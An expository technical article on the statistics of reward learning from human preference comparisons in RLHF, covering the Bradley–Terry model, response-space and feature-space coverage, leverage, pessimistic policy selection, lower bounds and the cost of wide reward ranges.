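# Feature coverage and response coverage in learning rewards from preferences

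## Learning a reward from a fixed set of comparisons

Reward learning from preferences trains an AI system on human judgments that are hard to write as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. A statistical model uses these choices to give outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and the system is then trained to produce outputs with a high reward. Developers of language models use this method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

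The reward is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, but training applies it to outputs that nobody has compared. Whether the estimate can be trusted on those outputs depends on coverage, or how the data relate to them. Response coverage requires the data to contain those outputs, or at least to come from a distribution in which they are reasonably probable. Feature coverage is weaker and requires only that the compared outputs differ from one another in the characteristics that matter, but this is enough only under an assumption about the form of the reward.

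### Prompts, responses and the Bradley–Terry model

A prompt x is the input to a language model, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability π(y|x) for every possible response, so a language model is a policy. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but theoretical work usually treats the whole response as a single choice. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the set of possible responses as "finite but combinatorially large".

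RLHF starts from a model already trained on example responses, called the reference policy and written π₀. For each prompt in a collection, π₀ or some other model produces two responses, and a person marks the better one. The comparison data consist of the prompts, the response pairs and the labels. Let μ(y|x) be the probability that the data-collection process produces response y to prompt x. Nobody gathers new labels once training begins, so the data are fixed.

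The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the labels to a reward r(x, y). It gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the probabilities the same. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that no number of comparisons can therefore reveal this constant. The model also cannot represent cycles in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

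To fit the reward, developers choose a reward class, meaning a set of candidate functions, and pick the member r̂ under which the observed labels are most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. In practice it means minimizing the sum, over all compared pairs, of

−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)).

A pair adds little to the sum when r̂ scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a lot when r̂ scores the rejected one higher.

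### Optimizing against the fitted reward

The next step looks for a policy π that earns a high fitted reward without moving far from the reference policy. The usual objective is

average of r̂(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departing from π₀. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Because r̂ is in the exponent, small errors in it can change probabilities a lot. With β = 0.1, overrating one response by 0.5 multiplies its probability, relative to correctly rated responses, by e⁵, or about 148. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest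 r̂.

Either procedure can optimize the learned reward too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward generally continued to rise. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). They attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the region in which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers are always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length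 long after it stops helping. In these experiments the KL penalty acted like early stopping, because it stopped the policy sooner along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence without improving the curve.

Whether optimizing an imperfect proxy causes a decline in true reward depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three responses whose reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The proxy orders the two common responses correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three. The proxy looks informative under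 the reference policy because the rare response hardly ever comes up, but strong optimization moves probability onto that response.

One remedy is pessimism, or judging each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data. Chen and colleagues show why it is needed in a simpler setting, where the learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons. One option has a true average reward of 1 and many observations, and the other has a true average of 0 and a single observation. A learner who picks the option with the higher observed average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset, because the single observation is sometimes high enough by chance to make the worse option look better. A pessimistic learner lowers its estimate for the option with little data, so it almost always chooses correctly when the dataset is large. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) apply the idea to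 preference data in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

### Coverage in the space of responses

A guarantee for a learned policy usually takes the form of a promise that it will do nearly as well as some comparator policy π. The comparator may be the best policy, or any other that one would be content to match. Response-space coverage asks how much more probable a response can be under the comparator than in the data:

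C = the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses,

with 0/0 counted as 0. C is 1 when the two distributions coincide and infinite when the comparator uses a response that the data could never contain.

The ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) matters because it converts an average under μ into an average under π. Suppose the squared error of r̂ averages ε over responses drawn from μ. Weighting each response's squared error by the ratio before averaging gives the average under π. The ratio never exceeds C, so the average squared error under π is at most C·ε, and the typical error is at most √(C·ε). If C is 4, the bound on the typical error is 2√ε, twice the typical error under μ. This bound holds regardless of which responses r̂ gets wrong. The argument does assume that ε is small, and even then the error under π can be large if C is large.

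Covering one comparator is a much weaker condition than covering every policy. All-policy coverage, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), takes the largest ratio over all policies under consideration as well as over prompts and responses. If every possible policy is considered, one of them always returns the response that is least probable under the data distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁹³⁹ sequences of 200 tokens, so under any data distribution some sequence must have a probability below 1 in 10⁹³⁹. The all-policy ratio therefore exceeds 10⁹³⁹.

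Single-comparator coverage avoids this number, but it does not suffice for every algorithm. A learner can do worse than the comparator because it underrates the comparator or because it overrates another policy and chooses it. Covering the comparator limits only the underrating. In the example with two options, the data cover the good option almost perfectly (C is barely above 1), and the naive learner still fails. Pessimism addresses the overrating, and *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses it to prove a guarantee for any comparator that the comparisons cover.

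Song and colleagues study a condition between the two, which requires coverage of every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference. They prove that ordinary RLHF with a bounded reward model succeeds under this condition, with a loss proportional to √ε times the largest ratio of such a policy's probability for a response to the reference's. This ratio can be huge for a particular response even when the KL divergence is small, because the divergence is an average over responses. For example, a policy can give one response a probability of 0.05, stay within 1 nat of the reference, and still have a ratio of e²⁰, or about 490 million, on that response.

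Even one sensible comparator can be out of reach. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Take a response of 200 tokens and a comparator that makes each token 1.1 times as probable as the data distribution does, for example 0.55 in place of 0.50. Few readers would notice such a change at any single token. On the whole response the ratio is

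1.1²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸.

If this response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the comparator, it has a probability of about 5 in a trillion under the data distribution. A sample of 600,000 responses to that prompt would contain it 0.000003 times on average. The ratio is very sensitive to the per-token factor and the response length. A factor of 1.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a ratio of only 7.3, while a factor of 1.1 per token over 400 tokens gives 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

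Some useful comparators are closer to the data. When the data come from π₀, the best-of-n policy has a ratio of at most n, because it can return a response only if that response is among its n draws from π₀. Response-space coverage is therefore a workable condition for mild selection among the reference policy's own responses, but it becomes very demanding for a policy whose wording differs somewhat throughout the response.

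### A table of unrelated rewards

If we assume nothing about the reward, we can represent it as a table with one entry for each prompt-response pair, where no entry constrains any other. The likelihood of the labels then depends only on the entries for responses that were compared. Changing the entry for an uncompared response from −10 to +10 does not change the fit, so the data provide no information about that entry.

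Even a response that appears in the data may be hard to rank against others. If people compared A with B and C with D, the labels don't show how A compares with C. Zhu and colleagues represent responses as points in a graph and comparisons as links between them. The data determine all reward differences only if this graph is connected. The problem is worse for a new prompt, because none of its responses have been compared.

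Song and colleagues tested how direct preference optimization treats responses that are missing from the comparisons. This method fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They created 500 responses with unrelated rewards between −10 and 10, generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 250, and trained on those comparisons. The average probability of the 250 unseen responses rose during training, although the data contained no evidence in their favour.

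*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds the gain from learning a table of rewards when the rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. After M comparisons, the expected reward of each uncompared response is still the overall mean, so a policy can gain only by selecting among the compared responses, of which there are at most 2M. The expected gain over the mean is therefore at most s·√(2·log(1 + 2M)), even if all of those responses suit the prompt at hand. This bound is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and about 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

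The same researchers tested this rate of growth on language models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. With noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, although for the smallest proxy a curve in log M fit about as well.

The test used 128 prompts that were absent from the training data. The gain on these prompts grew with the number of comparisons, even though a literal table of rewards would have contained no information about them. Neural reward models evidently generalize from compared responses to uncompared ones. The theoretical model allows for this only crudely, by letting different prompts share the same responses, and does not explain what makes the generalization possible.

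### Features and the linear reward

Transfer requires a reward class whose members tie the reward of one response to that of another. The simplest such class uses a feature map φ, a function that turns a prompt and response into a vector of d numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers,

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where the weights θ are unknown and the same for all prompts and responses. In a language model, as Zhu and colleagues note, φ is usually the pretrained network without its last layer. Their analysis holds φ fixed and learns only θ, whereas developers often go on training the whole network.

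A table of rewards is also linear if each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, so linearity alone does not restrict the reward. The assumption becomes a strong restriction when d is far smaller than the number of responses, because many responses must then share the same few weights.

The effect can be seen in an example with three responses, using features and weights from Song and colleagues. The features are (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃, and the true weights are (10, 1), so the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1. Suppose people compare only y₁ and y₂. They prefer y₁ about 98.9% of the time, and with enough labels a learner recovers the reward difference of 4.5. The feature difference between y₁ and y₃ is twice that between y₁ and y₂, so the learner can infer that y₃'s reward is 9 below y₁'s. (Song and colleagues write that y₃ gains probability,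 but that would require the weights in the opposite order.) If the reward were instead a table with a separate entry for each response, the same labels would not constrain y₃'s reward.

The data never contain y₃, so the ratio C is infinite here for any comparator that uses it. The inference is still sound, but only because the reward is linear in these features and the one compared pair varies in the direction that separates y₃ from the others. With thousands of features and noisy labels, the question is which reward differences between uncompared responses can be estimated from a given set of comparisons, and how accurately.

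## Coverage when the reward is linear in known features

Zhu and colleagues answer this question for the linear reward θ · φ(x, y), where only the d weights in θ are unknown. The comparisons limit the error in these weights more tightly in some directions of feature space than in others.

### The feature-difference covariance

For the i-th of n compared pairs, let

zᵢ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the chosen response with probability σ(θ · zᵢ), so the label depends on the two responses only through zᵢ. Fitting the reward is then ordinary logistic regression with the vectors zᵢ as inputs. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) relies mainly on the accuracy of this regression to bound the loss of the trained policy.

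The feature-difference covariance is the d × d matrix

Σ = (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)/n.

For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the average squared difference between compared responses along u. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally polite, uᵀΣu is zero when u is the politeness direction. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of zᵢ but leaves zᵢzᵢᵀ unchanged, so Σ depends only on which pairs people compare, not on which response they choose. Developers can therefore compute Σ before collecting any labels.

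Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights and e = θ̂ − θ its error. On compared pair i the fitted reward difference is off by e · zᵢ, and the average of the squares of these errors is eᵀΣe. The square root of eᵀΣe is therefore the typical error on the pairs in the data. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues bounds it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ f, where f = C · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

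Here C is a universal constant, I is the identity matrix, and B is an upper limit on the length of θ, which the learner also imposes on θ̂. The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over all reward differences the model allows. The learner chooses λ, a small positive number needed only when Σ has no inverse. If Σ has an inverse, λ can be 0, and f is then proportional to √(d/n)/γ for a fixed δ.

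The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in the labels. The curvature of the loss on a pair is the slope of σ at that pair's reward difference, which is at least γ. Moving the weights from θ to θ + e therefore changes the average loss by a linear term plus at least roughly γ · eᵀΣe. The linear term comes entirely from label noise, and its size is at most about √(d/n) · √(eᵀΣe), because the noise averages out over n labels but can point in any of d directions. When θ + e is θ̂, which has the lowest loss of all permitted weights, γ · eᵀΣe cannot exceed the size of the linear term. Dividing both by γ · √(eᵀΣe) gives √(eᵀΣe) ≤ √(d/n)/γ, up to a constant.

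### Leverage

The lemma concerns pairs like those in the data. Now take any two responses, compared or not, and let u be the difference between their feature vectors. The fitted reward difference between them is off by e · u. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this error into a factor for the weights and a factor for the pair:

|e · u| ≤ √(eᵀΣe) · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The first factor is at most f. The second is the leverage of u, which is large when the compared responses hardly differ in the direction of u. Jamieson's reinforcement learning lecture slides, *Linear Function Approximation*, use the same inequality to extend a bound on regression error from sampled situations to all others.

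When the compared responses have similar rewards, the slope of σ is close to its maximum of ¼, so the standard error of the fitted reward difference is about 2 · leverage/√n. The bound f · leverage is larger by a factor that grows with √d, because it must hold for all directions at once.

Suppose that φ has two features, the accuracy of a response and its formality. In half of the pairs the responses differ by (1, 0), a full unit of accuracy, and in the other half they differ by (0, 0.1), a tenth of a unit of formality. Then

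Σ = diag(0.5, 0.005).

A new response has a leverage of √(1/0.5) ≈ 1.41 if it differs from a compared one by (1, 0), and √(1/0.005) ≈ 14.1 if it differs by (0, 1). With 20,000 comparisons of responses with similar rewards, the standard errors of the two reward differences are about 0.02 and 0.2. The comparisons vary formality only in steps of 0.1, so estimating the effect of a full unit requires extrapolating to ten times that distance, and any error in the estimated weight grows tenfold. Because standard errors shrink with √n, reducing the larger one to 0.02 takes 100 times as much data, or 2 million comparisons.

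Response-space coverage cannot distinguish these two cases, because the density ratio is infinite in both.

When Σ has an inverse, the squared leverages of the compared pairs average exactly d. An unseen difference with a squared leverage well above d is therefore less well covered than a typical pair in the data. In the example, both kinds of compared pair have a squared leverage of 2, while the unseen difference (0, 1) has a squared leverage of 200.

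If we add a third feature, such as whether the response includes a warning, and it never differs within a pair, Σ becomes diag(0.5, 0.005, 0). This matrix has no inverse, and the leverage of (0, 0, 1) is infinite. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that moving the weights along such a direction doesn't change any comparison probability. No number of labels can therefore determine the third weight.

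Using Σ + λI in place of Σ makes every leverage finite but adds no information. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms inside f equal, so that f = C · B · √(2λ). The leverage of (0, 0, 1) is now 1/√λ. Multiplying this leverage by f gives C · B · √2 at every sample size, which is no better than the limit B the learner assumed at the start. For (1, 0, 0), the leverage stays near 1.41 while f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The gap in the data affects only reward differences between responses that differ in the third feature.

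### The pessimistic policy and its guarantee

We can turn these error bounds into a guarantee for a policy π by using its average feature vector ψ(π), where prompts come from their usual distribution and responses come from π. The average reward of π is θ · ψ(π). The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues also takes a fixed baseline vector v and proceeds as follows.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and compute Σ.
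2. Form the confidence set, which contains every weight vector w of length at most B with √((w − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(w − θ̂)) ≤ f.
3. Give each policy π a pessimistic value, which is the smallest value of w · (ψ(π) − v) over all w in the confidence set.
4. Return the policy π̂ with the highest pessimistic value.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. It is narrow in directions along which the compared responses differ a lot and long in directions along which they differ little. If the limit B plays no role, the minimum in step 3 has a closed form:

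pessimistic value of π = θ̂ · (ψ(π) − v) − f · leverage of (ψ(π) − v).

The algorithm thus takes the fitted value and subtracts a penalty proportional to leverage, computed with Σ + λI in place of Σ.

Theorem 3.2 gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any comparator policy π,

(average reward of π) − (average reward of π̂) ≤ 2f · √((ψ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(ψ(π) − v)).

The square root is the coverage coefficient of π. (The published statement takes the optimal policy as the comparator, absorbs the 2 into the constant C, and adds in a remark that any other policy can take its place.)

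The proof needs only the lemma, the choice of π̂ and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. By the lemma, the true weights θ lie in the confidence set with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that they do. The pessimistic value is a minimum over the set, so for every policy it is at most the true value θ · (ψ(π) − v). In particular, the true value of π̂ is at least its pessimistic value. That in turn is at least the pessimistic value of π, because π̂ has the highest. The loss relative to π is therefore no more than the gap between the true and the pessimistic value of π itself. If w is the weight vector that attains the minimum for π, this gap equals

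(θ − w) · (ψ(π) − v).

Both θ and w lie within f of θ̂ in the metric of Σ + λI, so they lie within 2f of each other, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives the theorem.

The bound depends on the data through n and Σ and on the comparator only through its average features, so it contains no response probabilities. If slightly different wording gives a comparator a density ratio of 190 million, its coverage coefficient here could still be 1 or 1,000, depending on how the wording changes the features. The bound also uses the leverage of the comparator's average features, which is at most the average leverage of its individual responses. If a comparator's responses differ from v by (0, 1) half the time and by (0, −1) the other half, the differences cancel, so its average reward relative to v is known exactly, even though the data determine neither response's reward well.

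The density ratio reappears when no two responses share a feature. Suppose there is one prompt, each response has its own feature, and the learner observes noisy rewards directly. The feature covariance Σ is then diagonal, with the data probabilities μ(y) as its entries. The squared leverage of ψ(π) is the sum of π(y)²/μ(y) over all responses, which is the average of π(y)/μ(y) under π and therefore at most the largest ratio C. Jamieson likewise gives the density ratio as the tabular counterpart of feature coverage. If the learner observes comparisons instead of rewards, Σ becomes the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph, and the requirement that the graph be connected becomes a requirement that the leverage be finite.

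### Differences within pairs and the baseline vector

A feature can vary widely across a dataset and still be useless for learning a reward if it never varies within a pair. Suppose half of the pairs consist of two French responses and half of two English ones. Language varies from pair to pair, so the covariance of the features themselves is large in that direction. But both responses in a pair are always in the same language, so Σ is zero in that direction and the labels contain no evidence on whether people prefer French or English answers.

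Tasks with several steps require both kinds of coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes coverage by a covariance of feature differences and by a covariance of the features at each step. The learner uses the first to estimate rewards and the second to estimate how actions lead from one state to the next. When rewards are observable, coverage by the second is enough.

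The baseline vector v makes the guarantee depend on differences as well. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The only possible comparison has the difference (0, 1), so Σ = diag(0, 1). If v = 0, the coverage coefficient of a policy that returns the first response is the leverage of (1, 1). This leverage grows without limit as λ approaches 0, because (1, 1) has a component along the first feature, which is the same for both responses. That feature cannot affect the choice between them, and setting v = (1, 0) removes it. This leaves (0, 1), which has a leverage of at most 1.

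For any fixed weights, subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so their order stays the same. It does change the penalty, which depends on how far a policy's average features are from v. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Another natural choice is v = ψ(π₀), the average features of the reference policy. Features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic, then cancel, because every policy is evaluated on the same prompts. The pessimistic value becomes a lower bound on the improvement over π₀. Since π₀ has a pessimistic value of 0, the pessimistic value of π̂ is at least 0. So whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, π̂ is at least as good as π₀, however poor the coverage is. With poor coverage, the learner may find no policy that it can show to be better than π₀, and return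 π₀.

What a learner is pessimistic about can affect its choice in other ways too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which maximizing the worst-case reward selects one option and minimizing the worst-case shortfall from the best option selects another.

### Maximum likelihood without pessimism

A simpler learner skips the confidence set and chooses the policy with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses to one prompt in which this greedy learner fails even though the data cover the best response well. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

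| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with y₂ |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with y₁, one with y₃ |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with y₂ |
| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best response is y₄, which was not compared with any other response. It differs from y₃ by (0, 1, 0), which is also the difference between y₁ and y₂, so n − 1 of the n comparisons help to estimate its advantage over y₃. The first weight is harder to estimate, because the only evidence about it is the single comparison of y₂ with y₃. People prefer y₃ in 73% of such comparisons, so there is a 27% chance that the one label favours y₂.

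In that case the fitted first weight is usually positive. This makes y₂ look better than y₃ and y₁ look better than y₄, so the greedy learner returns y₁ or y₂ and loses 1 or 1.1 in reward relative to y₄. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ cannot correct the mistake, because these responses have the same first feature.

Theorem 3.9 gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the greedy learner's expected loss for every n above 1, but one step of the written proof requires n to exceed 500. The proof multiplies the probability of the misleading label (at least 0.26) by the probability that the other labels are not too lopsided (at least 0.5) and by the loss of 1. Zhu and colleagues also simulated this example on smaller datasets, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 runs at each size. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, while the greedy policy stayed poor even though the weight error measured with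 Σ shrank as the lemma predicts. The error could still shrink because the comparison of y₂ with y₃ makes up only 1/n of Σ.

The pessimistic learner avoids the mistake because the leverages differ. With v = 0, the feature vector of y₃, and n = 1,000, y₄ has a leverage of about 1.0005, while y₁ and y₂ each have a leverage of about √n ≈ 31.6. Because f shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the penalty on y₄ vanishes as n grows, while the penalties on y₁ and y₂ stay roughly constant.

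If π̂ now denotes the greedy learner's choice, the policy with the highest fitted reward, then its loss relative to π is at most (θ − θ̂) · (ψ(π) − ψ(π̂)), and therefore at most f times the leverage of ψ(π) − ψ(π̂). This bound depends on π̂, which is unknown before the labels are seen, so a guarantee made in advance needs low leverage for the difference between the comparator and every policy the learner might choose. In the four-response case, y₄ and y₁ differ by (−1, 0, 0), which has a leverage of √n.

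Covering every policy is far easier in feature space than in response space. Jamieson cites Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem that sampling at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct, well-chosen points in the right proportions gives every available feature vector a squared leverage of at most d. The theorem also applies to feature differences, so if people can compare any two responses to the same prompt, some set of comparisons gives the difference between any two policies a leverage of at most √d. For d = 4,096 that bound is 64, whereas the all-policy density ratio for responses of 200 tokens exceeded 10⁹³⁹.

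Ordinary comparison data do not follow such a design. For d = 4,096, the theorem allows up to 8.4 million distinct pairs, and developers usually draw both responses from an existing model instead of choosing them for their features. Latham and Moharrami show that if all feature vectors have length at most 1 and the reference policy draws the two responses independently, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Σ is at most 2/d. Some direction of length 1 then has a squared leverage of at least d/2. The smallest eigenvalue can also be much smaller than 2/d. They also point out that coverage can be poor even when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

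Under stronger assumptions, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) later proved a guarantee for a greedy policy learned from fixed comparisons. It also argued that pessimistic methods often require too much computation. Its coverage coefficient uses the distributions of the compared responses, so the result is compatible with the four-response case, in which the data never contain the best response.

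### A matching lower bound

The pessimistic guarantee is close to the best that any algorithm can achieve. For problems in which the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, the upper bound on the loss is proportional to Λ · √(d/n) if γ and δ are fixed. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.10 that if d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times d · Λ², there is a feature map for which every algorithm loses at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) on at least one of these problems.

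The construction uses d/3 equally common prompts with three responses each. At each prompt, the first response is better or worse than the second by a small amount Δ, and both are compared with the third. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, which leaves about 6n/(d · Λ²) informative labels per prompt. Detecting a reward difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels. When Δ is about Λ · √(d/n), the learner cannot reliably tell which of the first two responses is better, and it picks the wrong one at a constant fraction of the prompts.

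Therefore, no method using the same labels can remove the dependence on d or on the coverage coefficient across all such problems. However, the construction keeps B at 1, so it does not show whether the factor 1/γ in the upper bound is necessary.

### The cost of a wide reward range

The factor 1/γ can be enormous, and the linear structure does nothing to reduce it. At a reward difference of t, the slope of the logistic function is

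1/(2 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ),

which is ¼ at t = 0, about 1/150 at t = 5 and about 1/22,000 at t = 10. The slope matters because lopsided comparisons have nearly certain outcomes. If a reward difference rises from 0 to 1, the share of people who prefer the worse response falls from 50% to 27%, and a few dozen labels can reveal the change. If it rises from 5 to 6, the share falls from 0.67% to 0.25%, and the learner needs thousands of labels to notice.

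Since f is proportional to 1/(γ√n), the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ². The proof of Lemma 3.1 uses the slope at t = 2LB for γ, where L is the greatest length of a feature vector, because rewards can lie anywhere between −LB and LB, so two responses can differ by 2LB. Latham and Moharrami also use this slope when they restate the result. With LB = 5, 1/γ² is about 485 million, compared with 16 when all rewards are nearly equal. The lemma as printed defines γ as the slope at t = LB, which makes 1/γ² about 22,600. That figure is correct when no two responses differ in reward by more than 5.

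The error bound grows with 1/γ partly because its analysis treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the model allows. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces Σ with a matrix that weights each pair by the slope of σ at its estimated reward difference, so close comparisons count much more than lopsided ones. The paper's bound for fixed data uses this matrix to measure the same vector ψ(π) − v. Its error grows at most with √(1/γ) instead of 1/γ, so the number of comparisons needed grows at most with 1/γ.

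Latham and Moharrami obtain a similar improvement for maximum likelihood. When the sample is large enough and features have length at most 1, the number of comparisons grows roughly as B²/γ. For B = 5, the leading terms of their original and refined bounds imply that the refinement reduces this number by a factor of about 14. However, 1/γ still grows exponentially with B.

The choice of pairs can matter more than the method of analysis. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study learners that collect new labels during training. They argue that exponential growth in the number of labels needed, as the reward range increases, is a real weakness of existing algorithms. Several of these algorithms compare responses from the current policy with responses from a much weaker one. The current policy then wins nearly every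 comparison, even with mediocre responses, so the labels contain little information about how to improve it. The paper's algorithm updates the comparison policy at intervals to keep the two closely matched, and the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range.

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot change its pairs, and Σ alone can overstate how informative they are. When pairs differ in a single feature, widening the difference always increases Σ, but the information about the weight is proportional to the squared feature difference times the slope of σ. This product peaks when the rewards differ by about 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the better response. A pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds 17 times as much to Σ as a pair at the peak, but provides about 1% as much information about the weight.

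## Coverage relative to any reward class

Linearity in given features is only one possible restriction on the reward. Under any restriction, a learner can generalize from the compared responses to a comparator policy if any two rewards in the class that nearly agree on the compared pairs also nearly agree on the comparator. Zhan and colleagues quantify this condition for an arbitrary reward class.

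### Error on the comparator per unit of error on the data

Suppose that the class contains the true reward r*, an assumption called realizability. For a candidate r in the class, let

Δ(y, y′) = [r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)].

This is the amount by which r understates the advantage of response y over response y′ to prompt x. The coverage coefficient of a comparator π, relative to a baseline policy b, is

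K = the largest value, over all r in the class, of (average of Δ with y from π and y′ from b) / √(average of Δ² over the compared pairs),

or 0 if that value is negative. Both averages also run over prompts.

The denominator is the typical error of r on the data, which a learner can bound. The numerator is the amount by which r underrates the comparator relative to the baseline. The numerator is signed, with no absolute value taken, because overrating the comparator does not hurt a pessimistic learner. The baseline serves the same purpose as the vector v did for linear rewards. If K is 3, a candidate with a typical error of 0.1 on the data underrates the comparator by at most 0.3. If some candidate matches r* on every compared pair and still underrates the comparator, K is infinite.

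Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, works like the pessimistic algorithm for linear rewards but uses a different confidence set. The set contains every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest. This replaces the ellipsoid around the estimated weights, so the algorithm needs no features. As before, π̂ is the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline.

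Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(average reward of π) − (average reward of π̂) ≤ c · (K/γ) · √(log(N/δ)/n),

where c is a universal constant and γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences the class allows. The bracketing number N measures the size of the class. It counts how many bands of width 1/n it takes to enclose the preference probabilities of every reward in the class. For a linear class with d features, log N grows like d · log n, so the theorem recovers the linear guarantee up to a logarithmic factor.

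The proof first shows that the confidence set contains r*. For any fixed rival to r*, the ratio of its likelihood to that of r* averages 1 over possible datasets. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the rival's log-likelihood rarely exceeds that of r* by more than log(1/δ). Extending this to all N bands adds log N, which is why ζ is a constant times log(N/δ). The proof then uses the fact that every reward in the set fits the labels almost as well as r* does. This limits the reward's mean squared error in preference probabilities to about log(N/δ)/n, and dividing by γ² gives a limit on its squared error in reward differences. The rest of the proof is the same argument about pessimism as before, with K used in place of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

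The worst-case optimization is computationally hard for most classes. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood margin with a penalty and alternating between gradient steps on the policy and on the reward.

### Density ratios and leverage as special cases

Let b be the distribution of the second response in each pair, μ₀ the distribution of the first, and C the largest ratio of π to μ₀. By Jensen's inequality, the square of the average of Δ is at most the average of Δ². Drawing y from μ₀ instead of π shrinks the average of Δ² by a factor of at most C. Therefore K ≤ √C for every reward class.

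An unrestricted class can reach this limit. K equals √C if every comparison pairs some response with the same fixed opponent and the comparator always returns one other response. K is usually smaller. When the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, the unrestricted class has K = √((M − 1)/2), where M is the average of (π/μ)² under μ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* uses M as the coverage number for unrestricted classes and notes that M never exceeds C. M can be far smaller. For example, suppose a comparator gives probability 0.001 to a response that is a million times rarer in the data, and otherwise nearly matches the data. Then √C is 1,000, but K is only about 22.

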